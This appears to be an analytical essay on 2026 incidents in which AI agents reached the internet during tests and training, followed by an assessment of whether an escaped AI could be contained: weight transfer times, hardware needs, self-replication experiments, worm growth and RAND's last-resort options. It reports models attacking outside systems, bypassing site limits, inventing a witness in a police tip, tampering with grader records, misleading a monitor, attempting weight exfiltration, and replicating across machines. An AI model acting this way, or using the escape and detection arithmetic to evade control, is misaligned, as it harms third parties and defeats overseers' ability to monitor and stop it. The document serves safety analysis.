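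Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that were shown the same computer output without the earlier history were much more likely to see signs of a real system. Anthropic now thinks the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about harm. The research model also looks less admirable than it did in July, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from around the point where it had stopped.

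Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This experiment is better evidence than the original transcripts because it tests an explanation by changing one thing at a time. The result doesn't excuse the people who set up the exercise, who had told Claude something false about its surroundings and hadn't said which systems were off limits.

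The experiments also exposed a problem with using one AI to guard another. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them.

### Models that had permission to be online

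In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken actions its testers hadn't authorised. They had deliberately switched off the model's hacking safeguards and given it internet access, so this was not an escape. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* says the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic reported more cases of this kind on October 9. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that worked around obstacles when they should have stopped. When a university's public analysis tool gave an error, Mythos Preview ran its own commands on the university's server to finish the calculation. Other models submitted real forms, one of them on a government site, or obtained public data without paying the fee. Anthropic considered the effects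 minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier ones.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a tip from an invented witness about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the killing. The police system marked the July 18 tip as spam and nobody followed it up. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Among the disclosed cases, this is perhaps the closest to influence through people, though Claude seems to have been filling in an example and not trying to deceive anyone.

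Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that new blocking tools stopped all the known cases in the company's tests. That is encouraging, but tools built after an incident ought to catch it, and a case nobody has seen yet would be a harder test.

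### OpenAI again, in September

OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes after July. In September, an agent in training found a gap in one that was supposed to have no internet access. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France".

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged this breach within 15 minutes, compared with 11 days in July, and a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the system that should have ended the run automatically failed, and the model kept going for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) discusses the delay alongside the kill-switch proposals then before American lawmakers.

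The queries look harmless, but the delay might have been harmful with agents as fast as those in July. The delay also shows why a company should time its shutdown from the alert until the model actually stops, because OpenAI did very well when measured by how fast a person responded.

OpenAI paused training with tools on its most capable models until it had fixed the gap, and said it would not resume training the model involved. It was the company's second such pause (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI also disclosed that its models had disrupted an Australian government site earlier in the year. Days later, it confirmed that they had taken information from US government websites during training and testing.

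### Broken barriers and open doors

News reports tended to call all of this escape, but the boundaries failed in different ways.

| Case | State of the boundary | Time until the developer noticed | Furthest condition reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents broke through a barrier | 11 days after they got back online | Network reach |
| Anthropic, four hacking tests | Operators left the connection open by mistake | Up to about three months for the July disclosures, about seven for the January case | Network reach |
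| Anthropic, real websites | Operators allowed internet access, but not these actions | 72 days for the police tip | Network reach, with one failed deception |
| OpenAI, September | A barrier had a gap, and an agent found it | Within 15 minutes | Network reach |

The cases at OpenAI are the real tests of the pessimists' claim that an AI will find flaws that the people containing it have missed. The July case supports the claim well. Staff had just repaired the package service, and within about a day of the tests restarting, agents found another way out through a flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about. The September case is weaker evidence because a more careful check might have caught the gap.

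Anthropic's hacking tests hardly bear on that claim, because Claude didn't have to find a flaw in anything to get online. Its operators believed it was at least one boundary step from the internet, but it was zero steps away. The tests are good evidence that people can be wrong about which channels they have left open.

In the engineers' favour, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a company review of recent tests in its own sandboxes found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary. Models had taken advantage of mistakes staff made in setting up several sandboxes, but had not compromised any outside system. An air gap, which several specialists urged in July, would have stopped both the OpenAI agents and the models in Anthropic's hacking tests from reaching the internet over a network. It would also have prevented the October cases,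 but only by stopping those models from doing work that required live websites.

### Carelessness or a warning

Many specialists blamed the set-up. Gina Neff, who heads a technology policy centre at Cambridge, said OpenAI hadn't built a secure enough sandbox, according to Briefly News' *OpenAI Agent 'Breaks Out of Sandbox' and Launches Cyber Attack*. Her Cambridge colleague Neil Lawrence called the break-out impressive but within the known abilities of leading models. LeCun, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly criticised OpenAI's precautions. OODA Loop's *What Happened* goes further, stressing that models picked up the habit of sharing ways to hack and cheat in ordinary training, where OpenAI couldn't blame the behaviour on a hacking test.

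OpenAI reported that it let a test continue after an alert on June 27. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It believes that its hacking incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

Others read the incidents as a warning about AI in general. Fortune (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote that nobody had a clear plan for all the risks and that people should expect similar incidents, which did follow.

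Carelessness explains how the models got online much better than it explains what they did there, since an open connection doesn't make a model attack a stranger's database. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm real targets. It is still high enough that a developer shouldn't rely on a model's restraint if a sandbox fails.

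Some of the models' behaviour can be traced to their developers' decisions. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and in simulations it became willing to break out of a sandbox and attack other companies. The model had behaved much better before that training. Anthropic had also dropped some of Mythos 5's training exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Staff had worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers dropping them a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

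So careless set-up largely explains these failures, which implies that developers can fix many of the causes. But these developers are among the best-funded AI companies in the world, and one of them had a second failure two months after promising to improve. Anyone predicting safety has to explain why the companies will become careful while they are racing each other. Still, these cases don't support Schneier's conclusion that control is futile. Between July and September, OpenAI cut its detection time from days to minutes, and the second breach did far less damage than the first.

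### Pursuing tasks

None of these models was a superintelligence. One couldn't raise the money for a phone number, and another wrote a police tip that went to spam. The OpenAI agents went looking for answers partly because they couldn't solve the problems. This makes it hard to extrapolate from these cases to a superintelligence. A much more capable model might solve the same tests honestly and have no reason to leave the sandbox, but developers would presumably give it harder tests, and it would be better at getting out if it tried.

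The models also showed no sign of having freedom as a goal. Anthropic found no evidence in its four hacking cases that agents pursued goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with each other. In some runs Claude tried to stop. OpenAI's agents did coordinate on a large scale, but they did so to finish their tests. The company described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

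OpenAI's findings on honesty are less reassuring. Its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on, and it found little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers. But Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to keep operators' observations trustworthy, and these models were already trying to tamper with what a grader saw just to get a better score.

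In these incidents, as with Russell's coffee robot, an ordinary task gave the AI enough reason to cross a boundary. The incidents are not evidence that an AI would leave the sandbox as an end in itself, or try to stay out after the task was over.

### Where the weights were

The companies have disclosed nothing to suggest that any model's weights left their control. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents it reported in July. OpenAI says its agents took credentials, code and data from Hugging Face. Its models were running on its own hardware throughout. In the September incident, the agent's only known activity outside the sandbox was asking a chatbot a set of questions. So no disclosed case involved a model copying itself out, let alone sustaining its own operation or getting beyond recall.

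This rests mostly on the companies' own statements. It is also only weak evidence about what the models could have done, since it concerns what they did. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's own research systems. An agent with that access could presumably reach its developer's model weights more easily than one that controls machines at Hugging Face, even if it has no interest in doing so.

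OpenAI had some trouble keeping track of copies of its own models. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked away the weights. On July 29, they found another, little-used version from the same family and shut that down too.

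## Whether an AI that reaches the internet can still be stopped

The AI models that got loose in 2026 gained network access, but no one has reported that they went further. Before it became impossible to stop, a model would still have to copy out its weights, run them on someone else's hardware, and make new copies faster than people removed them. People who claim that a connected AI is a step or two from being uncontained tend to skip these stages, each of which gives people a chance to stop it.

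### Moving the file

The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Companies with closed models mostly keep their size secret, so a terabyte is only a rough guide to how large those are. The copying time depends on the speed of the connection.

| Speed of the connection | Where one might find it | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | A slow home line | About nine days |
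| 1 gigabit a second | A fast office line | A little over two hours |
| 100 gigabits a second | A link between data centres | 80 seconds |

These times assume that the AI can read the file and has the whole connection to itself, which may not be true of an agent in a sandbox. Still, they show how fast operators would have to react. In September, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop a model that had got online, long enough to send out a terabyte at 1 gigabit a second. If they had stopped it at the 15-minute alert, only about a ninth of the file could have left, which is too little to run the model.

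Developers can also limit how much data leaves a data centre. If a service sends out a million answers a day at 4,000 bytes each, that is 4 gigabytes. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would not affect customers, but a terabyte of model weights would take at least 100 days to copy out. The cap works even if nobody understands what the AI is trying to do. However, the AI must not be able to change the cap, and some connections have to be exempt because developers move weights between their own data centres.

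Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks the size of its files would give an escaping AI away. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the report on Palisade Research's May 2026 experiments, replies that large model transfers are routine wherever people work on AI. O'Reilly's argument is therefore more convincing when a stolen copy arrives at a law firm than when it leaves an AI company.

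Some agents could spread without moving any model weights. *Personality self replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which can run on a user's own machine while a company elsewhere runs the model behind them. Such agents differ mainly in their instructions and saved notes, which might fill a megabyte and take less than a second to send, even over a slow home connection. The company running the model can still cut an agent off if it can identify the account, but an agent built on an open-weight model could switch to another host. A superintelligence whose developer had kept the weights private would gain much less this way, because its notes would have to be used with a weaker model.

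An AI might also misbehave without leaving its developer's machines. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the evaluation group METR concluded in May 2026 that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments", in which they do unauthorised work on those machines. This should be the easiest kind of failure to reverse, because the developer owns the hardware and can turn it off. The AI also avoids having to copy a terabyte, which would be slow and easy to notice.

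### What a copy needs to run

A copy can run only if someone loads it onto chips with enough memory to hold it. Many AI chips have 80 gigabytes each, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, and in practice probably two machines with eight chips each. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the rent for two such chips at $5 to $8 an hour, so 16 chips would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or roughly $350,000 to $560,000 a year. They would draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 American homes.

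A company could easily pay this, and the power use would be barely noticeable on a grid. An AI with no bank account would find it harder to pay. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use, and one of Anthropic's models later failed to get the money for a phone number.

Simple software can rent servers once it has money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes agents that rent servers to distribute files and use the proceeds to set up more agents. A person starts the first one, and after that the agents are meant to run without help. The researchers tested the code only on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. The agents rent ordinary servers, which are far cheaper than machines that could run a leading AI model. The project suggests that an AI trying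 to keep itself running would have less trouble with the software than with selling enough to cover its rent.

An AI could steal computing power instead, but relatively few machines on the internet have suitable chips. Palisade's researchers think finding such machines that are both reachable and poorly defended is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

Efficiency gains are lowering these barriers. Palisade tested two Chinese models of the same size, one generation apart, on a single chip. The older model never produced a working copy of itself in 25 attempts, while the newer one did so in 4 of 31. Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives yearly efficiency gains of between 3-fold and 60-fold for training a model of a given ability, but nobody has shown that the hardware needed to run one falls as fast. If it did, an ability that takes 16 chips today would take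 about two after two years at the slower rate, and less than one after one year at the faster rate.

These gains don't shrink an AI that already exists, so a model that escapes with a terabyte of weights would still need hardware that can hold them all, unless it can compress them or train a smaller successor, probably with some loss of ability. Scarce hardware should therefore hold back the largest models most. Nobody knows how much hardware a superintelligence would need. If it could run on a gaming computer, it would have millions of places to go, but if it needed a whole data centre, it would have very few, and their owners would probably notice.

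### Tests of self-replication

Bengio and colleagues found that models had kept themselves running only in certain laboratory settings, and that these demonstrations fell far short of robust persistence. Much of the evidence came from tests that split the job into parts. On one such benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task. Success at the parts can overstate an AI's ability to do the whole job, because an AI that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time will complete all ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

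*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, also describes a substantial gap between completing the separate steps of replication and replicating under realistic conditions. But its conclusion about replication rests on two 2025 studies whose findings conflict. The review fairly summarizes what 2025 models could do, but later experiments have made it out of date.

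In experiments in May 2026, Palisade's researchers told a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI there. They ran the test more than 1,000 times, with different models and instructions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead.

| Model | Released | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, counting refusals as failures |
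|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused. This makes sense for measuring ability, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, however.

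The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

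The targets were easy. Each had a planted weakness, suitable chips and none of a company's usual defences, and the model knew where to find it. O'Reilly called such test environments "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He is right that the success rates are weak evidence of what would happen on real networks. But the rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months against the same target, which is harder to dismiss.

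Evidence that models will try to copy themselves without being told to has grown much less than evidence that they can. Palisade's models were following instructions. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic said that none of the models in its July incidents tried to copy itself out. Researchers have provoked such attempts, however. After training on documents which said that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. A criminal could also tell a model to spread, so it could happen even if models never tried to on their own.

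### When copies outrun removal

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes an AI worm that researchers released on an isolated virtual network. The worm could keep running on a model small enough to fit on one chip. Individual agents often failed to break into a machine, but the worm was resilient because other copies kept trying until an attack worked.

If each copy makes *r* new copies a day and lasts *L* days before somebody removes it, such a population grows when *r* × *L* is greater than one on average. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders took that long to find and remove each copy, the population would grow as long as each copy made more than one new copy every 10 days. Each copy would have to make more than one a day if defenders removed every copy within a day.

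In the May experiments, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes once the model had a suitable target. If each copy made another every hour, one copy would become about a thousand in ten hours. On the real internet, the copies would spend most of their time looking for vulnerable machines, and growth would slow as those ran out. Good security therefore helps by lowering *r* and shortening *L*.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments on cheaper targets, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that its researchers got 15 TV boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The larger GLM-5.2 completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed.

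Anthropic projected that small models could become capable enough to self-replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication in commercial data centres and expected parts of the process to take days on weak hardware. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells closed models and was warning about open ones. Its results still weaken the argument that scarce hardware would limit an AI's spread, because that argument assumes the AI needs specialised chips.

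Criminals have already taken over cheap devices on a large scale. In 2025, a network called Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. If every 15 of them could run a model as Anthropic's boxes did, they could support 120,000 copies. That is an upper limit because the devices are in different homes, with slow connections between them. A model that takes minutes to write a sentence also poses little threat to anyone watching for it. However, police often disable ordinary networks of this kind by seizing the servers that control them, and Anthropic pointed out that a self-replicating AI would have "no centralized point to shut off".

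An AI could become impossible to eradicate without being very intelligent or very harmful. The Conficker worm began spreading in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, long after its makers had stopped using it. Anthropic's researchers recommend preparing for a world in which AI replicators are "here to stay". Weak models might be a nuisance that people manage like spam.

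### Finding it before it spreads

An escaped AI would be easiest to shut down in the first hours or days, when there would be few copies of it. Each copy of a large model would need hardware that somebody owns and pays to power. If a copy rented machines from a cloud company, it would leave a trail of payments, and the company could switch the machines off. The AI would also risk being noticed if it did anything important.

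In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed, it could already be running elsewhere. It might have worked out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers, or moved to a rogue state's data centre. They also doubt that companies would act on a warning, because data centres earn money and companies have found reasons to dismiss earlier signs of trouble.

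The incidents of 2026 support part of this reply, since some went unnoticed for months even though the models weren't trying to hide from their operators. OpenAI took 11 days to notice its July breach, long enough to send out more than 100 terabytes at 1 gigabit a second. The developers did respond once they understood what was happening, and OpenAI paused training twice, so the claim that companies ignore warnings now looks too strong.

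An AI that escapes unnoticed could still be discovered later. It has to keep finding hardware, and every new machine is another chance for someone to detect it. It could lower this risk by staying mostly inactive, but it would then gain very little. This constrains an AI that needs to grow quickly more than one that could wait on a few machines while hardware became cheaper.

Refuge in a rogue state depends on people rather than hacking. A government that sheltered an AI would presumably want something in return and try to control it, so the AI might have exchanged one set of operators for another. But no one else could reach it by ordinary means. The same is true if an AI persuades someone to publish its weights.

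Responders also need to know what they are dealing with. Hugging Face announced its July break-in before it knew whose AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president. Officials who had never agreed on who could order a data centre to shut down would lose time deciding in the early stages, when time matters most.

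### Last resorts

If copies of the AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider measures that would harm everyone. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. Vermeer assumed an extreme case in which an AI threatens human well-being on a vast scale and can keep running without human maintainers.

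One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The AI might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The power grid would be more vulnerable, so the attack might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

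Another option is to shut down the internet, which people built to survive the loss of many of its parts. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks.** This would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- **Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have headquarters in the United States, which makes this the most practical approach. Most lookups would fail after about a day. But the system exists for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
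- **Disconnecting cables and the buildings where networks meet.** The world has more than 1,000 of these buildings and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 buildings and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Any of these would interfere with banking, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and power stations, but none would destroy any copies of the AI. A shutdown could slow its spread and stop the copies from coordinating, but people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

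Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would seek out and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though still speculative. The hunter would have an important advantage, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find hardware wherever it could. But the hunter would have to be independent enough to win and obedient enough to stop afterwards, and Vermeer isn't sure that one system could be both.

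He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't provide a reliable solution and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. His conclusion is persuasive for the case he studied, but it doesn't rule out stopping an AI with ten copies in two data centres, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting a building's power. He thinks such measures would probably be better where responders can identify specific targets.

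### Which conditions a superintelligence could remove

For the models of 2026, reaching the internet has been reversible. No disclosed run left a copy of the model on outside computers, even though some runs ended long before the developer found out about them. Developers benefited from three conditions that might not last: there were few or no outside copies, hardware was scarce, and the AI was detected before it had spread.

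The number of copies matters even if investigators are far better at finding them than police are at finding escaped prisoners. If investigators had a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would have about a 90% chance of finding all of ten copies. With 100 copies, the chance of finding them all falls to 37%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Improving the investigators helps much less than reaching the AI while it has only a few copies.

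Of the conditions for stopping an AI, a superintelligence could most plausibly defeat detection. Operators already miss things that models do openly, and a system that understood their monitoring better than they did could act when they were unlikely to notice. Losing detection could also undermine another condition, because a system that stayed hidden long enough could make many copies of itself. An automatic limit on outgoing data would still help because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

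Scarce hardware would be harder to overcome, since even a superintelligence needs chips and electricity. It might write software that uses them far more efficiently, but there is presumably some minimum it needs to run, and nobody knows whether that is a warehouse full of chips or the chip in a television. Hardware is also becoming less scarce every year as people build more of it.

All three conditions help only if people are willing to shut the AI down. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its users campaigned to get it back, even though the chatbot had no known plan to survive. A superintelligence that ran hospitals or earned a country much of its income might not need to hide its copies. Its operators could know where every copy was and still decide that turning them off would do too much harm.
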